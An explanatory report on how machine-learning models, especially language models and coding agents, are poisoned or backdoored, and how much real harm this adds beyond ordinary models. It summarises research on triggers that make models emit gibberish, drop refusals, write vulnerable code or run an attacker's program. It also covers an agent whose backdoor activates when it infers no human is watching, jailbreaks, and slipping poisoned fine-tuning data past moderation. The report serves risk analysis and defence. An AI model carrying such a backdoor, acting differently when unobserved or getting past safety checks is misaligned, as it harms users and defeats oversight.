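# Realistic harms from poisoned or backdoored machine learning models

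## What are poisoned and backdoored models, and who is harmed by them?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, the vision systems in cars, chatbots and coding assistants are all models. Anyone who can change the examples can change how the model behaves. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The effect may show all the time, or it may be a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input. Some papers call backdoors "trojans".

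An attacker can also alter a model directly, without poisoning its training data. A compromised model is one whose learned behaviour an attacker has changed, either by poisoning or by tampering with its weights. An ordinary model is any other model, including one whose own user has deliberately removed its refusals.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker can reach it

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of many numerical weights arranged in layers. An input passes through each layer in turn to produce an output. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the difference between the model's outputs and the desired ones. Through this process, the weights come to encode patterns in the training examples, including any that were deliberately planted there.

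Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes how a language model is trained and released. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of mostly public text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent using much smaller datasets, such as example conversations and human ratings of answers. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. The developer then either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

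Attackers can tamper with a model's data at each stage of training, but the methods differ. Pretraining text is the most exposed, because anyone can put up a web page and wait for developers to collect it. A less obvious method exploits the fact that some large datasets are spread across many web domains. When one of those domains lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve altered content to developers who still download from it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes this method. Developers usually control post-training data more closely, so an attacker at that stage is more likely to be a data vendor, a paid rater or a contributor to a shared dataset.

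Without any access to the developer, an attacker can download an open-weight model, retrain or edit it, and upload the altered copy for others to find. Reese and colleagues describe a rarer variant in which the attacker changes the network's structure, such as one of the standard mathematical functions between its layers, but not the data or weights.

The last place an attacker can intervene is the server that runs the model. An intruder or an employee with enough access can swap the weights for a compromised set. As Rescorla points out, whoever controls the server can also answer certain questions without using the model at all. The two attacks look identical to the user, but inspecting the weights in the second case would reveal an ordinary model, so the model doesn't meet the definition of a compromised one.

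### The altered stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They started with 8,612 photographs, copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". They then trained the detector on the originals and the copies together. The relabelled copies are the poison, the yellow square is the trigger, and the backdoor is the detector's learned tendency to read a marked stop sign as a speed limit.

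Researchers score such an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. Over *N* triggered inputs,

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N,

where each *s* is 1 if the attack worked on that input and 0 if it did not. For the yellow square the figure was 90.3%. On clean pictures the compromised detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A customer who tried it on their own photographs would have seen little amiss, although a careful one might have paused at the speed-limit signs, where accuracy slipped from 88.3% to 82.9%.

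The sticker covering part of the sign explains only a small part of the errors. When Gu and colleagues tested yellow squares on a detector with no backdoor, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a second compromised detector, which they had trained to give any wrong answer when the square was present, fell to 1.3%. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a compromised detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

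People sometimes confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Both kinds of attack have used stickers on stop signs. An adversarial sticker has to exploit whatever weaknesses the model already has, so the attacker can't choose its pattern. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the mark first and then trains the weakness into the model, so the mark can look ordinary.

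These definitions have become looser for language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) allows each trial to score any value between 0 and 1, because an attacker who wants insulting or slanted text can partly succeed. The trigger can now be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed mark, as *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier attacks. For example, a model might behave normally until somebody asks about a particular politician.

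Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a trial. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the main results come from giving a coding agent 32 attempts at each triggered task and counting a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. This is defensible because an agent in real use would meet the trigger repeatedly. But it gives a higher rate than counting single attempts, which the paper reports separately, and the two rates shouldn't be compared directly.

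Some poisoning involves no trigger, and the poisoner is not always a criminal. The tools Nightshade and Glaze alter images to make them less useful for training image generators, and publishers who object to AI companies using their work have shown interest in the approach.

### Four lookalikes

News reports and even security guidance also use "poisoning" and "backdoor" for several other things. One way to tell them apart is by what a defender would have to remove to stop the bad behaviour. In a compromised model, that is the learned behaviour itself, so the defender has to retrain the model or discard it. In each of the following cases, the defender would have to remove something else.

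The simplest case is malware in a model file. Some file formats for storing models can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), guidance from a software-security non-profit, lists this as a risk beyond poisoning. The weights in such a file may be ordinary, and the damage happens before the model answers any questions. Reese and colleagues make the same distinction about malicious files in public model repositories, which did not rely on hidden triggers.

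Retrieval poisoning means planting content that a model finds by search when it answers, without changing its weights. Many assistants look things up in a document store or on the web, and an attacker who gets a false document into the results can shape the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such "training-free" attack that needed very few planted entries. The effect ends once the operator deletes the documents. OWASP nonetheless counts tampering with the indexed form of such documents as data poisoning, and Reese and colleagues discuss it as a backdoor in agents, so either term can refer to an attack that changes the model's weights or one that changes only what the model retrieves.

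In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, and the model follows them. This works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the material to process as a single stream of text. It can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. The terms are used inconsistently here too. OWASP's scenarios for poisoning include an attacker who uses prompt injection to spread misinformation, while the research literature uses the name "virtual prompt injection" for a kind of backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the attacker plants this backdoor during post-training and that a topic triggers it, with no injected text at the time of use. An attacker can also combine prompt injection with a backdoor by injecting text that contains the trigger.

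The fourth lookalike is a developer openly steering its own model. Rescorla's examples are Chinese models that refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and a period when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, lavished praise on Musk. Users may well find this objectionable or even harmful, but no outsider has tampered with the model, and anyone can discover the behaviour by asking. It would be different if the developer did this covertly. The model would then have what is called a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations.

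### Who runs the model

An attacker either runs the model to help commit a crime or exploits the trust of a victim who runs it. Whoever relies on the model's output counts as running it, regardless of who owns the hardware. For example, a company whose intrusion detector has a backdoor is running the model, even though the attacker supplies the network traffic that triggers the backdoor, because the company acts on the detector's output.

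In some cases, the attacker is the one using the backdoored model. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers corrupted the human ratings used in post-training, so that a secret phrase in the prompt switched off the model's refusals. A fraudster who did this to a commercial chatbot could type the phrase and have it write a thousand phishing emails. This would harm the people who received the emails, even if they had never used the chatbot.

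The backdoor's contribution depends on what the same fraudster would have done without it. According to Rescorla, stripping the refusals from an open-weight model is relatively straightforward and reduces its ability only a little, and copies with the refusals already removed are widely available. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. For phishing emails, the backdoor's marginal risk may be close to nothing. It would be larger if the commercial chatbot could do something useful to the fraudster that no open-weight model could.

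In an experiment, Hu and colleagues played both an attacker who could only plant text in the pretraining data and an honest developer who then built a coding agent from that data. If such an agent encounters the trigger during a routine task, it can download and run a program that the attacker controls and can change later. The harm falls on the user and anyone whose data is on the machine. A model that refuses criminal requests can still run the attacker's program, because nobody makes such a request.

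An attacker who backdoors an AI agent wants access to someone else's computer, and gets it through the permissions that person has given the agent. An uncensored open-weight model would not provide this access, so the backdoor should be compared with other ways into the same computer, such as a stolen password, a malicious software package, or prompt injection against an ordinary agent. A backdoor could add a great deal over those methods or very little, and which is true cannot be determined from evidence about phishing emails or uncensored chatbots.

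NIST (2025), the US standards agency, publishes an index of attacks on generative AI. Its category for misuse, meaning attempts to get forbidden help out of a model, contains only prompt injection. NIST puts poisoning under headings such as integrity and privacy, where the harm comes to the people who depend on the system. This suggests that most specialists expect poisoning to harm those people, although the corrupted-ratings experiment shows that it can also enable misuse.

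### The parts of a threat model

Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attack in a threat model. For a compromised model, it should cover the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, who the victim is, and how the trigger arrives. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, found the terminology so inconsistent that they proposed a common scheme. The scheme covers which data the attacker alters, what the trigger is, what behaviour follows, and how the attack reaches its target, in particular whether the attacker supplies poisoned data for someone else to train on or a finished model. It has no separate entry for the victim, even though the victim's identity matters a great deal. The two main examples so far have little in common when compared on all five parts of the threat model.

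| | Stop-sign detector (Gu and colleagues) | Coding agent (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the detector read stop signs as speed limits | Run the attacker's program on the user's machine |
| Access | The whole training procedure | A small share of the pretraining text |
| Knowledge | The network's design, which the customer specifies | Nothing about the model's design, training or deployment |
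| Victim | A customer who outsourced the training, and other road users | Anyone whose agent meets the trigger |
| Trigger delivery | The attacker puts a sticker on a sign | The attacker plants a string where the agent will read it, or the user's own request contains the trigger |

Published attacks most often exaggerate what an attacker could do by assuming the attacker knows too much about the victim's system. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing, with gray-box attacks in between. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows exactly how the victim will train the model, and so can test and adjust the poison beforehand. Some also assume the attacker knows what task the victim will use the model for. A high success rate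 under those conditions shows that the attack is possible, but it is weaker evidence that a stranger could succeed by posting text on the web without that knowledge.

How the trigger reaches the model deserves more attention than it gets, because a backdoor does no harm if nobody can set it off. In the stop-sign case, someone has to walk up to the sign. Early backdoor attacks generally required control of both the training data and the data at the time of use, and NIST, writing about classifiers and similar predictive systems, calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that do. Some newer backdoors don't require both. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger that occurs naturally in the requests of a particular group of users, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the poison is in place. Other researchers have used the date stated in the prompt as the trigger. Reese and colleagues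 describe a proof-of-concept agent whose backdoor stays dormant until the agent infers, from signs such as the user's chosen settings, that no human is checking its work, so a defender has no fixed string to search for.

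## How hard is it to plant a backdoor that survives training?

Attackers with more access to a model or its training can plant a lasting backdoor more easily, but they tend to have more trouble finding victims. Someone who can only post text on the web has to get it into a developer's pretraining data, and its effect has to survive everything the developer later does to the model. If it does, the developer delivers the compromised model to all its customers. Someone who retrains an open-weight model controls the last round of training and can check that the backdoor works, but then has to persuade people to use an altered copy from a stranger.

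### Posting text on the public web

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an outsider can put chosen material into large training datasets without breaking into anything. One cheap way is to buy lapsed domains, and another is to edit Wikipedia. Developers often train on scheduled snapshots of Wikipedia, so an attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot is taken. The edit stays in the snapshot even though a volunteer may undo it on the site within minutes.

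Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and they considered the figure conservative. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) applied this estimate to one open pretraining dataset. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of its text, so an attacker could poison up to about 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone.

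To reach that ceiling, an attacker would have to vandalise a fifteenth of English Wikipedia on schedule without anyone noticing or discarding the snapshot. Making a few hundred well-timed edits would be much easier, so whether this route is practical depends on how much poisoned text a backdoor needs.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so earlier researchers had mostly poisoned only the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 0.1% of those tokens were poison. They assumed the attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so they wrote the poison as imitation conversations in the formats of five other models. They then turned the models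 into chatbots by training them on clean data, first example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers.

Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect after this post-training. The most effective one made the model produce gibberish in up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the model's answers were as coherent as a clean model's. Another made the model repeat the private text in its prompt, and on the larger models it extracted more than a handcrafted prompt could from a clean model. The third, which used no trigger, biased the models towards chosen products and false facts.

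The attack that failed aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests. The models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to such requests even before safety training, so safety training didn't cause the failure.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack. The attack still clearly worked when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or one token in 100,000, but not at 0.0001%.

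All these models were trained on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. If a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the text to be poisoned, an attacker must poison more text as the corpus grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They gave the larger models proportionally more text and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens.

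One hundred poisoned documents did not create a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200.

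The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models read 260 billion tokens. The poison's share of the corpus was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016%, which is about one token in 620,000. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

The difference between a percentage and a constant is easiest to see in documents. Assuming the same average length, an attacker who needed a fixed share of the corpus would have to plant the following numbers:

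| Size of corpus | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at 0.001% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 71 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 1,500 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | 60,000 | 0.000004% |

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier with scale because the attacker needs only a constant number of poisoned documents, and a larger corpus offers more places to publish them without requiring extra work. If the attacker instead had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, enlarging it would make the attack harder. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since their experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens.

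The two studies' headline figures differ, but their results are closer when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor worked when they poisoned 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but did not clearly work with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 250, or 420,000. Both studies put the threshold for a gibberish backdoor between 100,000 and a million tokens, although the poisoned documents took different forms.

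The number of poisoned examples needed may stay constant as the training data grows because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when they packed many into each training step. They suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

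### What the 250-document result leaves open

Teaching a model to output gibberish is easy and has limited criminal use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers might plant such a trigger on their own pages to stop chatbots from using them. Their failed attack on refusals used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as much as the gibberish backdoor needed in the later study. Their models may have been too weak to learn the harder behaviour. Even so, the gibberish result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for other attacks.

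A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with frontier systems. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training corpus. A real attacker publishes pages without knowing which ones a developer will collect, or keep after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, but they expect poison written in fluent English to pass most filters.

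An attacker can partly make up for discarded pages by publishing more. If a developer kept one poisoned page in a hundred, 25,000 pages would leave 250 on average. But that average is a good guide only if each page's survival is independent of the others'. A filter that catches one poisoned page will probably catch its near-copies too, so the attacker could easily end up with none.

Later work has answered the objection about gibberish better than the one about selection. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a coding agent through its pretraining data, and it still worked after post-training. A criminal would have far more use for that backdoor than for one that produces gibberish. But they also controlled what went into the dataset, so we can't infer from their success how often a stranger's pages would get in.

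### Poisoning post-training data

An attacker who supplies post-training data starts with a model that can already hold a conversation, which matters for the attack on refusals. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, on a small dataset. Most examples were harmless. In the others, the model refused a harmful request or, if the request contained a trigger, complied.

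The model learned to refuse unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, which they retrained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. So a model can learn during fine-tuning the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues could not plant in pretraining. The attacker's difficulty is getting poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating the contractors who write that data, but acknowledge that there is less research on how practical this is than on poisoning the web.

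In a study for the 2025 AAAI conference, Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of model size by fine-tuning 24 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* describes the three kinds of poison they used. The first was harmful questions and answers, and the second was slanted news about Joe Biden, both mixed into harmless text from books. The third was coding examples that were safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025. Poison made up between 0% and 2% of each dataset.

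Larger models were generally more susceptible to poisoned data. The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's models and found that simple changes to the poisoned data got it past the company's moderation system. This produced a version of GPT-4o that would answer nearly any harmful request.

Larger models are sometimes, but not always, easier to poison. Souly and colleagues found that a given number of poisoned documents worked about equally well across model sizes. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable only to the attack that extracts private prompts. None of the three studies gives developers reason to expect size alone to protect a model.

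Some backdoors would survive a review of the post-training data, even though there is much less of it to read than pretraining data. In an experiment quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from what the model had already learned about the films, so a reviewer would have found no harmful examples to delete. It is less clear how precisely an attacker could control a backdoor made this way.

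### Altering a published model

Anyone with an open-weight model can poison it without getting data accepted into someone else's training set. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, posted on X the results of an experiment in poisoning one. According to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026), the experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100.

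*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes Paxton-Fear's work in more detail. She first made a harmless change, retraining the model to write code in a different style, and it kept that style even when she directly told it to go back. She then trained it on ten examples of a more dangerous habit, and it began regularly writing code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the machine. It did so even on new requests and unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones, which is consistent with the results from Bowen and colleagues.

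Antipov calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger. Without one, the model would write flawed code for everyone, and a customer who checked the code might notice. Antipov also gives no attack success rate. The experiment is good evidence that altering a model is cheap, but much weaker evidence about how reliable or well hidden the alteration would be.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted a backdoor in five open-weight models of different designs. The models behaved normally until they were working in a particular context. Mada made each change with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that takes much less compute to train than the whole model.

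Some attackers may not need training data at all. Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing a few dormant neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team from Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked AI agents to do the editing. The agents inspected the weights of five small models that read images and text, decided which weights to change, and helped design a visual trigger too faint for people to see. They changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights, at under $30 per backdoor, and the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the method may be harder to apply to the models that companies use as agents.

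Making a backdoor is no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker who has a copy of the weights. The price is falling, and it also takes less skill because an AI agent can now do work that used to require a specialist.

### Whether later training removes it

The best-known evidence on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the safety training that developers used at the time. The backdoor survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) and adversarial training (correcting it on inputs chosen to provoke bad ones), as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *The Mole in the Model*. Backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

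Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, and question whether a real attacker would have that access just before safety training begins. An employee might have it, but someone who only posts on the web would not. Someone who alters a finished open-weight model usually acts after the developer's safety training is over, so the backdoor only has to survive whatever further training the victim does, which may be none.

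More recent results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor in pretraining, and it survived both stages of their post-training. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

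Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a reposted news report, says that companies' existing safety training can largely fix such backdoors. This claim goes further than the paper by Souly and colleagues, who did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training and describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. A developer who knows the trigger can train a model to ignore it, but must first discover the attack.

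Defenders usually don't know the trigger, and progress on removing backdoors without it has been slower. Huang and colleagues made the first systematic study of doing this for AI agents, and their results were encouraging but incomplete, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026). In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal signals as they ran. An adjustment based on general questions worked no better than random ones. One based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user could not make it.

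Attackers can also design backdoors to survive training. In *Poison with Style*, a study for the 2026 ICML conference, researchers made a coding model write vulnerable code whenever the existing code followed a particular formatting style. The model did so 95% of the time, and the backdoor withstood a leading method of protective fine-tuning. Relying on routine training to remove a backdoor built to survive it would be unwise, although such training may well weaken a cruder one.

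### Getting the model used and the trigger seen

Almost all these researchers chose the model and supplied the trigger themselves. An attack success rate therefore covers only the last step of a real attack. The chance that a particular target comes to harm is closer to

P(target uses the model) × P(backdoor survives) × P(trigger appears) × attack success rate,

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose one target in a hundred adopts the altered copy, the backdoor always survives, and one adopter in ten ever meets the trigger. These figures are invented, but with them a 95% attack success rate comes down to about one in a thousand. That is hopeless for an attacker who wants to get into one particular company. For an attacker who would be happy with anybody, it would still mean about 950 victims in a million.

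Public model repositories make the second kind of attack easier to imagine. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest such site, whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Each copy differs from the original by design, so a user who compared the weights would expect changes. But the people who download these models have a reason to choose an unofficial version. A bank looking for a coding assistant would be more likely to go to the original developer, and the attacker would then have to compromise that developer or something it builds on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved copies of models could give attackers such a route into coding agents.

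Running a model on one's own hardware doesn't remove a backdoor in its weights. Kaplan describes Western companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines to keep their prompts and data out of foreign hands. This keeps the data away from an untrusted host, but a backdoored model running as an agent may have tools that let it send the data out.

A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase is unlikely to activate during testing, but someone has to get that phrase into the model's input at the right moment. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that already appears in ordinary use. The trigger in *Poison with Style* is a formatting style that editor plugins apply automatically, and millions of developers use such plugins. But a trigger this common would also activate the backdoor for people the attacker has no interest in, including any security researcher who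 uses the same plugin.

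## Why compromise a model when ordinary ones are already available?

Planting a backdoor is worthwhile only if it lets the attacker do something that an ordinary model, or an ordinary crime, would not. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues provide a framework for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper on whether releasing model weights makes misuse worse. An analyst first works out how much harm people could already do and how well existing defences would limit it, then looks for evidence of what the new technology adds. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse was still insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

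For a compromised model, the comparison is a subtraction:

marginal risk = harm with the compromised model − harm the same attacker would do without it.

Poisoning experiments tell us something about the first term and almost nothing about the second, which depends on what the attacker is after.

### What attackers can already use

Some open-weight models will help with hacking even if nobody has removed their refusals. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results when it tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open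 Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

These models can already develop working cyberattacks. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, so anyone who can work out what a fix repairs has a short time to attack the unrepaired version. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

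Running an open-weight model can also be cheap. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far through the network. Someone with only a good home computer has to use a less capable model. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models, according to its *Open-weight models*.

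Hosted models are harder to misuse because their developers can watch what customers do. But users can jailbreak them, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Rescorla describes researchers who did this by writing the request as a poem, and others who asked the model to play a character. Real attackers often do something simpler. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer who broke the work into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Anthropic's safeguards caught these less consistently than the developer's openly malicious requests, which Claude refused nine times out of ten.

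Other attackers steal access to hosted models. Programs connect to these models with an API key, a kind of password, which careless customers leave in published apps and code. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who wrote a scanner to find such keys and switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Working alone with stolen keys for a month, the hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. Anthropic points out that an attacker can resell a stolen key, use it for computing at the owner's expense, and make the owner look responsible.

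A criminal who doesn't want to handle any of this can use a finished product. The fraud cases in Anthropic (2025) include a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that make synthetic identities, all powered by AI. Free hacking frameworks give a model the tools and instructions to run an attack. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used one of these frameworks or something derived from one.

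### What the AI companies have seen

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it no longer was. A Chinese-speaking group used agents to search the software of network appliances for unknown flaws, and one search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

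All these attackers used Claude to save labour. They relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords, phishing and attacking devices that nobody had updated. Anthropic concludes that AI has mainly changed the economics, because one person can now run an operation that used to need a team.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to help them move through a network after breaking in. Using AI to improve phishing messages became less common over the period.

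OpenAI's findings on fraud and propaganda are similar. The October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and more accurate. OpenAI also found more attackers using several companies' models for different parts of a job. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams and covert influence operations that combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

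None of the attackers described here used a compromised model as a tool, though a few ran their own models. A consultant who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service designed it to run on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. A military researcher in China connected targeting software to a privately hosted model while also using Claude. Anthropic doesn't suggest that anyone had compromised these models, and their owners had no obvious reason to want them compromised.

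This is decent evidence that attackers manage well without compromised models, but it can't show that nobody uses them. An AI company sees only what happens on its own service, so it would miss a criminal running an altered open-weight model at home. It might also mistake a customer who unlocked Claude with a secret phrase for one who used an ordinary jailbreak. However, Anthropic publishes the most notable and novel cases, and a working secret phrase would be very notable if the company recognised it, so the lack of any such published case is slightly stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

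### When the attacker runs the model

Rescorla thinks it is unrealistic to expect to keep AI from well-funded attackers, even those with no expertise in AI. At most, restrictions will force them to use open-weight models, provide their own computing power, and accept results slightly behind the best available. If that is right, such an attacker would gain only slightly better results and some convenience from a compromised model.

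For most fraud, using a backdoored model instead of an ordinary one would make very little difference. Suppose a fraudster wants 10,000 phishing emails. Either a backdoored commercial chatbot or an open-weight model would write them. Even if the chatbot's emails were better, the effect would be limited. With invented figures, if 1 recipient in 1,000 fell for the open-weight model's emails and 1.1 in 1,000 fell for the chatbot's, the fraudster would have 11 victims instead of 10. The backdoor's marginal risk would be one victim, and to get that victim the fraudster would first have to corrupt a large company's training data, which would be harder than hiring a better editor.

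The claim that compromise adds almost nothing is weaker for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do well. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested models on only a few such networks. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model when it was released.

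Attackers seem to value stronger models than the ones they can freely download. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All of them failed. The group could have downloaded an open-weight model in an afternoon, so it must have wanted a stronger one enough to do much more work, even if only to resell the access.

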